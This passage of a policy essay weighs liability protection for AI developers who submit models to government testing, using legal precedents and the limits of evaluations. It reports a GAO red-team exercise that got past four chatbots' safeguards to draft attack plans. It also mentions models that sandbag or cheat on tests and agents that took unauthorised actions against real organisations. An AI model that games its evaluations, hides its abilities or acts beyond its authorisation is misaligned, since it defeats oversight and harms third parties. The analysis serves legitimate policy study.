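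*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. After the *Riegel* decision, lawsuits over devices with premarket approval fell compared with lawsuits over risky 510(k) devices. The protection therefore worked, although claimants' lawyers tried to avoid it, for example by alleging manufacturing faults instead of design faults.

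The study, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, also measured how lawsuits affect innovation. Major lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and while one was active, the company it targeted was about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product of the same kind. Other companies that made such products slowed down about half as much. But the effect did not spread to other products, patenting did not slow, and new products returned to their earlier rate from about the second year after the lawsuit ended. Lehane could fairly cite the 40% drop as evidence that liability slows companies down, but the recovery suggests that the damage is limited, at least for a company with many separate products. A frontier developer may have one main model underlying nearly everything it sells, so a lawsuit over that model could slow the whole company.

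Devices introduced during or after a lawsuit also appeared to be safer, because a smaller share of the problems reported with them involved injury or death. This measure is rough because nobody knows how often doctors used each device, and the share can fall simply because people report more minor faults. But the companies also filed more patents related to safety, which supports the view that lawsuits made them pay more attention to safety.

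Protection from lawsuits may lead companies to take more risks. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael 2020) found that approvals in high-risk product categories rose after *Riegel*, relative to the change in low-risk categories. Doctors also changed how they used devices, as they might if they expected to bear more of the liability themselves. The rise in approvals could be good or bad for patients, because the new devices may have included valuable ones that manufacturers had been afraid to sell. The FDA also still had to approve each device, whereas a developer with immunity for giving CAISI access would not need approval to release its model.

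Device makers and doctors responded to liability, which is relevant to Trout's doubt that AI companies would respond much to it. However, neither group believed it was in a race of historic importance.

Galasso and Luo also found that secrecy can protect a company without any change in the law. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of certain devices report problems in summaries that it kept out of its public database. It collected 5.8 million reports this way before journalists exposed the programme. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but hidden ones did not, because lawyers can hardly build a case on a pattern of failures they don't know about. CAISI no longer publishes its research, which may already be giving developers some protection of this kind without Congress or the developers having to bargain for it.

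### Anti-terrorism products and the SAFETY Act

The SAFETY Act of 2002 is much closer to the proposed exchange, because companies choose whether to apply. Congress passed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when makers of products such as bomb scanners could face enormous claims if an attack succeeded. A seller submits its product or service to the Department of Homeland Security for review and can receive one of two main levels of protection.

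The lower level, called designation, caps the seller's liability. Under the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), the seller must buy as much liability insurance as the department requires, and it can't owe more than that amount for all the claims arising from an attack. The department may not require more insurance than sellers can reasonably get, or so much that the premiums would unreasonably distort the product's price. Victims can't recover punitive damages, and the court subtracts from their award any compensation they are entitled to from other sources.

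The higher level, certification, adds a presumption that the seller has the "government contractor defence", which courts developed for companies that build equipment to government specifications. Before certifying a product, the department must review its design and determine that it will perform as intended and is safe for its intended use. Claimants can overturn the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when giving information to the department. Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015) describes the presumption as the act's most significant protection.

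Suppose a similar law covered the ten hospitals' case and the department had required $500 million of insurance. If the developer had only a designation, the hospitals would still have to prove negligence and could together recover at most $500 million of their $2 billion loss. They could be fairly sure of collecting that money, because the developer would have to be insured before the attack. If the developer had a certificate, the hospitals would probably get nothing, even if they proved that it had recklessly ignored a danger, unless it had also misled the department.

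The Department of Homeland Security had approved more than 1,000 products and services by about the programme's fifteenth year, HSToday reported. The department's *Approved Technologies* shows that many recent approvals went to the security programmes of particular buildings, including the Philadelphia Eagles' stadium and One World Trade Center in New York. The owners of those buildings would have had guards and cameras anyway. The approvals may have led them to improve their security, but a count of approvals can't show whether they did, or how many products would have stayed off the market without the act.

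The statute is meant to avoid rewarding companies for what they would do anyway. One criterion for approval is a substantial likelihood that nobody will deploy the technology unless the seller gets protection. A similar criterion for AI would count against OpenAI and Anthropic, which have shared models for government testing since 2024 without protection, and in favour of a developer that had not shared its models. It would also give developers a reason to refuse access until they received protection.

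### The first attempt to use the act in court

No court had tested the SAFETY Act's protections by the end of 2015. In October 2017 a gunman fired from a suite in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas and killed 58 people at a music festival. The hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, had hired a security contractor with a SAFETY Act designation. In July 2018 MGM sued survivors, asking federal courts to rule that the act protected it from their claims. The Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018) reported that MGM argued the contractor's protection extended to the hotel company.

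Brian Finch, a lawyer who practises in this field, thought MGM was wrong and called its lawsuit the first test of the act, according to the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*. The act also applies only to events that the Secretary of Homeland Security determines to be acts of terrorism. Pashkoff (2018), in *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*, asked whether the department would agree that the shooting qualified.

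MGM also used the act to move survivors' lawsuits from state to federal court. More than 4,400 people had made claims against MGM, which then settled virtually all of them, according to *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*, by its law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson. No court appears to have decided how far the cap or the presumption reaches, so after more than twenty years sellers still can't be certain how much protection they have, though many have considered it worth applying for.

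The comparison with AI is weaker when it comes to the kind of product protected. The act covers technology designed or obtained for the specific purpose of preventing terrorism or limiting its harm. If a bomb scanner fails, the victims are usually no worse off than they would have been without it, whereas a frontier model might be what makes an attack possible. A security product built on a frontier model might qualify for the act's protection, but the general-purpose model itself probably would not.

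### Sharing information about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is much narrower. It protects a company only from lawsuits over sharing data on cyber threats, and only if the company follows the act's rules on removing personal details. The company can still be sued over the weak security that let the attackers in. A similar law for AI would protect the information developers give to CAISI without affecting claims for harm.

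Homeland Security built an automated exchange for the data, but companies used it mainly to receive information. The department's inspector general reported in 2020 that few participants contributed anything. A second report, in 2024, found that the volume of data shared had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022 and that the number of participants was at its lowest since 2017. Much of the drop in volume occurred because a single federal agency stopped contributing, so it is weak evidence of how companies behaved.

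These figures probably understate how much companies share, because the act also protects them when they exchange information directly with each other. But fear of lawsuits was evidently not the only thing that kept companies from contributing to the government's exchange. Preparing the data takes staff time, and a company that contributes nothing can still receive what others send. AI testing differs on that last point, because a developer can't learn what CAISI would find in its model without letting CAISI test it.

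The act also shows that such a protection can lapse. It expired on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress revived it that November with a short extension. The longer renewal in the June 2026 House draft appears not to have become law by December, and it is unclear whether the protection is in force. A developer deciding whether to show CAISI a damaging test result would want to know that the protection would still exist when somebody sued.

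### A defence for following a security standard

Ohio has offered companies protection from liability for the harm itself since 2018. When customers sue a company because poor security led to the theft of their data, the company has an affirmative defence if it maintained and followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised standard, such as NIST's. No official checks the programme in advance, so a company learns whether it qualifies only in a lawsuit. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's law, passed the same year, protects companies only from punitive damages.

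No published study appears to have measured whether these laws led companies to adopt better security or suffer fewer breaches. The effect would be hard to measure. A company with better security may discover and report more breaches, and many large companies follow the same standards because their customers demand it. The best evidence would probably come from small companies that operate in one state, which have less reason to adopt a standard without the law. A researcher could compare their security spending in Ohio and in a neighbouring state before and after 2018. Until someone does this, Ohio's law is a precedent for how to write such a defence, but not evidence that it works.

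### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation has a much older bargain, which offers a small protection, usually to an individual. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

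The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and offered limited protection to people who used it. Many pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so from 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, received the reports instead. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it waives the fine or suspension as long as the pilot reported the incident within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot had not committed another in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still record the violation.

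The system has received well over a million reports. Nobody can say how many of them the waiver prompted, because it came with confidentiality and a neutral recipient. But the history suggests that protection from punishment was not enough while the regulator itself read the reports. CAISI's closeness to the White House could similarly discourage developers from being candid.

The aviation waiver also takes nothing from victims. It covers only penalties owed to the government, so an injured passenger can still sue the pilot or the airline. A developer that reported a fault within ten days could receive a similar waiver of fines under a state safety law. That waiver would take nothing from the hospitals, but it would do little to ease the developer's fear of a $2 billion verdict. A pilot facing the loss of a licence is also in a very different position from a company with a legal department.

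### Liability for old aircraft

Another aviation law comes closer to real immunity. In the 1980s the makers of small aircraft blamed lawsuits for a collapse in their business, and Cessna stopped building its piston-engined planes. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most accident claims against the manufacturer of a small plane once the plane was 18 years old. Congress required nothing of individual manufacturers in return, but it hoped they would resume production, and Cessna did.

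In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied how the exemption affected accidents. The age limit allowed a useful comparison, because a plane's legal position changed on a fixed date while the plane itself hardly changed. They found that planes became less likely to have an accident once their manufacturers were exempt. They also found signs that owners and pilots had become more careful, as one would expect if they could no longer count on damages from the manufacturer.

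This is consistent with the prediction that protection from lawsuits makes accidents more likely. The manufacturer of an 18-year-old plane can do little to improve it, but the owner can maintain it better and the pilot can stay on the ground in bad weather. Owners and pilots seem to have prevented some accidents in response to losing their right to compensation. The manufacturer had also been fully liable for the plane's first 18 years, so it still had a strong reason to design the plane well. Immunity for testing an AI model, by contrast, would begin on the day of release, when the developer can do the most to prevent harm.

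Some victims of AI misuse could also take more care. Hospitals, for example, might spend more on security if they knew they could not recover damages from a developer. The passenger in the railway station could not have taken any such precaution. The 1994 act reflects this difference by preserving the claims of people who were not aboard the plane. It also preserves claims against manufacturers that knowingly concealed a defect from the FAA. A law modelled on it would protect a developer from claims by its own customers but leave it liable to the passenger and the hospitals, which is nearly the opposite of the protection for misuse that Ball proposed.

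### Where the cases agree and where they conflict

Companies sought the SAFETY Act's protection in large numbers but contributed little to Homeland Security's other voluntary scheme, the exchange of cyber data under the 2015 act. The SAFETY Act covers a loss that could bankrupt a company, while the 2015 act removes a risk that most companies may never have worried about much. SAFETY Act approval also has commercial value, and the Las Vegas contractor displayed its designation prominently on its website. The difference in participation supports the view that developers who stay away from CAISI would want protection from the claims themselves. But some would apply mainly for the seal of approval, which the government could give them without limiting anyone's right to sue.

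Studies suggest that lawsuits made medical devices safer, but that ending manufacturers' liability for old planes made those planes safer. Both results make sense if liability matters most for whoever can still reduce the risk. For a newly released model, that is mainly the developer, which can retrain it, add filters and close accounts. The developer is therefore more like a device maker than a company whose planes left the factory 18 years ago. An open-weight developer is in between, since it can do a lot before release but almost nothing afterwards.

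The strongest protections also tend to follow the deepest reviews. Premarket approval and SAFETY Act certification are the two federal reviews that remove most of a claimant's case, and both require officials to decide first that the product is safe enough for its intended use. Ohio is a partial exception, because its defence can defeat a claim without any official review, but the company has to prove in court that its security met the standard. None of these laws gives a company immunity for harm done by its product merely for letting the government examine it, so SB 3444's federal route would have had no real precedent among them.

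## Whether government tests are good enough to decide legal questions

CAISI and UK AISI test one version of a model, in the time the developer allows, to measure how well it performs certain dangerous tasks and how well its safeguards hold up. Unlike the FDA when it approves a medical device, they don't decide whether the model is safe enough to sell.

### What the two institutes measure

CAISI focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. The UK's AI Security Institute tests for similar dangers. It also lists research on whether models behave as intended, whether they could evade human control and how they might influence people's views.

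The British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models now did better than experts with doctorates at writing laboratory procedures and solving problems in laboratory work. In 2023 models could manage hacking tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and by 2025 they had begun to complete some that usually need ten years' experience. These results would help the passenger poisoned in the railway station to show that the developer could have foreseen the danger, but they wouldn't show that a novice could have followed the model's instructions without poisoning himself.

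Most people who have sued AI developers over injuries so far did not allege the kinds of harm that government tests look for, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. A jury would have learned almost nothing from those tests about the cases of the boy who killed himself after using a chatbot or the woman whose disturbed son killed her. Khan similarly criticizes OpenAI's federal blueprint for leaving privacy, discrimination, fraud and consumer harms out of its definition of safety. The omission is defensible because catastrophes are worse, but it is also convenient for the company.

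A product can pass every test and still be dangerous if no test covers the relevant danger. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes how an American company's laboratory cleared a liquid medicine for sale in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. CAISI chooses its tests far more sensibly, but a clean result in chemistry is not evidence about whether a model might contribute to a suicide.

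### Staff, money and access

CAISI has about $15 million to spend this year, according to Transformer. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. IFP, a think tank, considers $15 million too little for the tasks the administration has given the centre. The sum is also less than 1% of the amount at stake in the hospitals' case. UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which Transformer puts at almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Others report an eightfold difference in funding, but they leave out the loan.

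CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. UK AISI's director reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had tested more than 30 models (Beaumont, 2025). The two counts aren't comparable, because one model can go through several evaluations, and neither shows how thorough the tests were. Better evidence comes from Transformer, which reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but a court could hardly rely on findings it can't see.

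The centre has still published some assessments. NIST's page lists one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after news of the pause in publication, and in July CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Officials seem more willing to publish findings about foreign models than about American ones, but American liability protection would mostly apply to American models.

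Under the 2026 executive order, the American government gets at most 30 days with a model, and a developer can offer less. British access is even less secure. In September 2026, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had its Mythos 5.1 model (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American officials judged them secure, Bloomberg reported (carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). By October the institute was testing the latest models again. The British government has also decided to disband the ministry that houses the institute, and one member of the House of Lords said such a reorganisation takes a year, or "three generations of frontier AI models" (Computer Weekly).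 If an American statute accepted British tests, a decision by either government could close a developer's route to protection.

### Four chatbots and two attack plans

A test run in spring 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, shows how much a court could learn from a government test. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators chose four widely used chatbots, Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They randomly assigned two to a plan for an explosive device that would kill many people and two to a plan for an attack on the electrical grid. They then tried to get past the chatbots' safeguards without telling the companies.

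All four products resisted at first, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts. The investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience, checked what they safely could, and concluded that the plans were largely viable.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test captured only one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance, and didn't support comparisons between the products. When OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from, GAO referred the company to the description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had in the end supplied information someone could use in an attack.

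The report gives a victim's lawyer good evidence of foreseeability, because no developer can now claim to be surprised that determined people get past its safeguards. It is much weaker evidence of uplift, because the investigators were experienced and used other sources, so they might have produced plans nearly as good without a chatbot. To measure the difference, GAO could have given a second team the same task with only a search engine. The report also can't show that any one company was careless. A court would want to know whether a better safeguard was available at a reasonable price, and GAO didn't compare safeguards.

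Under SB 3444's federal route, OpenAI and Anthropic would have qualified for liability protection with their access agreements and a published protocol, even though auditors could get past the companies' safeguards in half a day.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose evaluators try ten times to make a model break into a copy of a hospital network, and it fails every time. A model that succeeds in 26% of attempts would produce ten failures in a row about 5% of the time, so the evaluators can't confidently rule out a success rate that high. After n failures and no successes, the highest rate they can't rule out with 95% confidence is

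1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n when n is large. They would need about 300 straight failures to bring it down to 1%. Even then, an attacker who could try 200 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt were independent of the others. NIST has published guidance, numbered AI 800-3, which argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. Lawyers could then at least question the assumptions.

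A pass also doesn't settle whether the developer took reasonable care. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and the tests catch it 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A model that passes still has about a 9% chance of having the fault (0.08 / 0.88). If the fault creates a 10% chance of the hospitals' $2 billion loss, the expected loss after a pass is about $18 million. If a further $5 million check would have found and removed the fault, a developer that declined it would be careless under Learned Hand's formula, even though its model had passed.

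By the time of a trial, everyone knows that the model helped the attacker, so passing the government's test can no longer show that the model was safe. The pass is still useful evidence of care, because it helps show what the developer had reason to believe on the day of release. But it is rarely the only relevant evidence, since the developer may have received warnings before or after release.

Test scores can be too low or too high. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in July 2026 that tests run with little computing power may understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). A foreign intelligence service could well spend more on an attack than the testers spent on the test. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and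 Beaumont says his staff have experimented with ways to detect models that play down their abilities. Models can also cheat by finding the answer through a shortcut, which may raise their scores above their real ability. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

AI agents are harder to test than chatbots because they take many steps. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on evaluations, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026) that earlier methods would check only whether, for example, an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could make a huge mistake and still pass such a check. The AP reported that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Khan says that even cyber, chemical and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods.

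Test results from March may be a poor guide to the product that somebody misuses in September, because developers keep changing their models and customers connect them to software that no evaluator saw.

Supporters of legal protection can fairly point out that jurors already know what went wrong and rely on experts paid by the two sides, while an official who examined the model before anything went wrong had neither problem. That is a reason to let the jury read the official's report, and perhaps to give it special weight on the dangers it covers, but it doesn't justify ending the case before anyone has compared the report with what the developer did next.

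### Who pays for harm during a test

A test can also cause the injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, and models in UK AISI's tests took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In October, CAISI and two other American agencies responded with NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a control incident as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. Organisations should build their controls expecting that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

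The practices include coordinating with the people affected, but they are voluntary and give nobody a right to compensation. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that they leave victims dangerously exposed.

If a developer runs the test itself, a victim can sue it for negligence. If CAISI runs it, the victim can also consider suing the United States. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue over the negligence of federal employees, though a judge decides the case and cannot award punitive damages. The Act excludes decisions that involve official discretion. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine to sue because they alleged that officials had broken mandatory rules on licensing it. Suppose a CAISI evaluator carelessly leaves a test network connected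 to the internet, and the model destroys a clinic's records. An evaluator who ignored voluntary practices would not have broken a mandatory rule, so the government would have a good chance of defeating the clinic's claim. Congress could greatly help victims by making some of the practices binding on CAISI.

An American clinic harmed by a British test would probably have to sue in Britain, because American courts rarely hear claims against foreign states. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court refused to hear a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad. In Britain, people have been able to sue the government for torts since 1947.

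The clinic would therefore want to sue the developer as well. The developer would reply that officials had asked for a copy without full safeguards and had controlled the network. The clinic would say that the developer knew better than anyone what its model could do and should have insisted on a safer setup. A court could plausibly hold both the developer and the government responsible.

The fairest solution is probably for the government to take over the developer's liability for tests that officials run, as long as the developer disclosed the risks it knew about. The clinic could then collect from the Treasury, and the developer wouldn't have to fear helping with the tests.

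### How legal stakes could improve testing

If test results decided lawsuits, developers would have a reason to pay for good tests. Drug companies have helped pay for FDA reviews since 1992. If CAISI tested 20 models a year and charged $4 million for each, it would collect $80 million, more than five times its current resources. In the earlier safeguard example, immunity was worth $10 million even to the careful developer, so a careful developer that already shared its models could pay the fee and still benefit.

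Developers would also have to provide more to government testers if the statute made protection depend on full cooperation. Private evaluation firms can't insist on full cooperation because the companies that hire them can limit their access or dismiss them, as the Associated Press notes.

The tests might become clearer if a law gave legal effect to passing them, because somebody would then have to define the pass mark that CAISI lacks. *Certified Safe* suggests borrowing from the way American regulators certify aircraft. The regulator would list each requirement for a model's release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met it. Khan adds that agencies normally have to invite public comment and give reasons before they change binding rules, which makes it harder for companies to rewrite the standards quietly. However, *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody yet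 knows how to write a complete list of requirements or build reliable experiments for all of them. A statute would give people a reason to solve these problems, but the problems would matter in court as soon as it took effect, even if nobody had solved them.

### How they could spoil it

Much of the value of testing now comes from engineers and evaluators talking freely about things that look odd. If a developer could lose its immunity because of the result, and immunity would have been worth $700 million in the hospitals' case, its lawyers would want to attend. They would advise the engineers to answer only the questions they were asked. The statute could punish concealment, but it could hardly punish an engineer for not mentioning a hunch.

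Developers might also train their models to do well on the test instead of making them safer. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so his company kept the data for its chemistry questions away from the models. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that also tests models on data withheld from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Keeping the data secret helps, but a developer that puts every model through the same test will learn roughly what it contains.

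In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. University researchers had noticed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions in ordinary driving. Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but an AI developer could get a milder version of the same result by accident if it kept adjusting a model until its test scores improved. In both cases the remedy is to test the product people use, at times the company doesn't choose.

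Officials would also come under pressure. A failed test would be expensive for a powerful company, which might complain to the White House or sue the agency. Five Democratic senators asked in August 2026 how a developer could appeal against a classification under the new federal framework, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. If a result affects legal rights, it is only fair to allow an appeal, but appeals take up staff time and reward officials who avoid disputes. Some officials might instead fail any doubtful model, because they may have to explain to Congress why they passed one that later helped to kill people. A small centre whose leaders keep changing, and whose staff report informally to the White House, seems more likely to err on the side the president prefers.

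Finally, the testers would have to spend time in court. If the hospitals' case depended on whether the developer had passed, both sides would want the evaluators' notes and several days of their testimony. Federal departments can restrict their employees' testimony in private lawsuits, but a judge would struggle to decide what a test had shown without hearing from someone who ran it. Three or four such cases at once could occupy a large part of CAISI's technical staff.

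### A legal right that depends on a secret

Campus Technology points out that customers won't know which tests the government ran or what counted as a pass, because the cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409 and the framework that applies it are secret. Officials have a good reason for some of this secrecy, since a detailed benchmark for cyberattacks would also help people build models that are better at carrying them out.

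Secrecy is tolerable while the result only affects when a company releases a model. It would be much harder to defend if the result took away the hospitals' claim, because the hospitals wouldn't know what the standard was and so couldn't argue that it was too low.

The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), where two companies argued that the government had caused a stealth aircraft project to fail by withholding secret knowledge. The Court held that neither side could win on an issue that judges couldn't examine without exposing state secrets. That case concerned a government contract and might not govern a tort claim. If judges took the same approach, though, the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof. A developer relying on an affirmative defence would have to prove that it passed, and might be unable to. If the law instead set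 a presumption in the developer's favour, the hospitals would have to overturn a test result they couldn't inspect.

The government could instead issue a short public certificate naming the model version, the test date and the dangers tested, and keep the test questions secret. The certificate would settle whether the developer had passed, but the hospitals still couldn't challenge the quality of the test. Congress could let a judge or an expert with a security clearance examine the secret material for them. Unless Congress did so, a classified test should count as one piece of evidence at most.

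The threshold has another defect as a basis for protection, which publication wouldn't fix. It classifies models by how good they are at cyberattacks, not by whether their developers have controlled the danger. A model below the threshold may never be examined more closely. Basing protection on the threshold would reward developers either for building a less capable model or for building a dangerous one, depending on whether the protection went to models below the threshold or to covered models.

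### Two kinds of test

Legislators could avoid some of these problems by separating exploratory tests from tests with legal effect. In an exploratory test, evaluators would look for anything alarming, using classified knowledge and whatever methods they liked. They would tell the developer what they found, and nobody could use their report in a lawsuit. A test with legal effect would follow published rules, use questions the developer hadn't seen, and leave a record that a court could examine.

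American aviation works somewhat like this. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. Congress bars the use of the Board's reports in lawsuits for damages, so investigators can draw frank conclusions without deciding a lawsuit. Courts do admit the facts investigators gather, so victims can still prove their cases.

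The weak point is that an exploratory test may find a danger the legal test doesn't cover. The developer could then pass the legal test and release the model, even though both it and officials knew about the danger. To prevent that, the statute could withhold protection against claims about the danger until the developer had shown, in a further test with legal effect, that it had dealt with it. The hospitals would also need to be able to ask the developer what it knew, even if they couldn't obtain the report. Developers would then be somewhat more guarded in exploratory tests, but less so than if a jury could hear every remark.

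Exploratory tests and tests with legal effect would need separate staff, since an evaluator who had learned of a model's faults in confidence could hardly ignore them when grading it. CAISI could not do both kinds of testing well on $15 million a year. It would do better to keep the exploratory work, for which it can draw on other agencies' classified knowledge, and leave the tests with legal effect to licensed private bodies that it checks.
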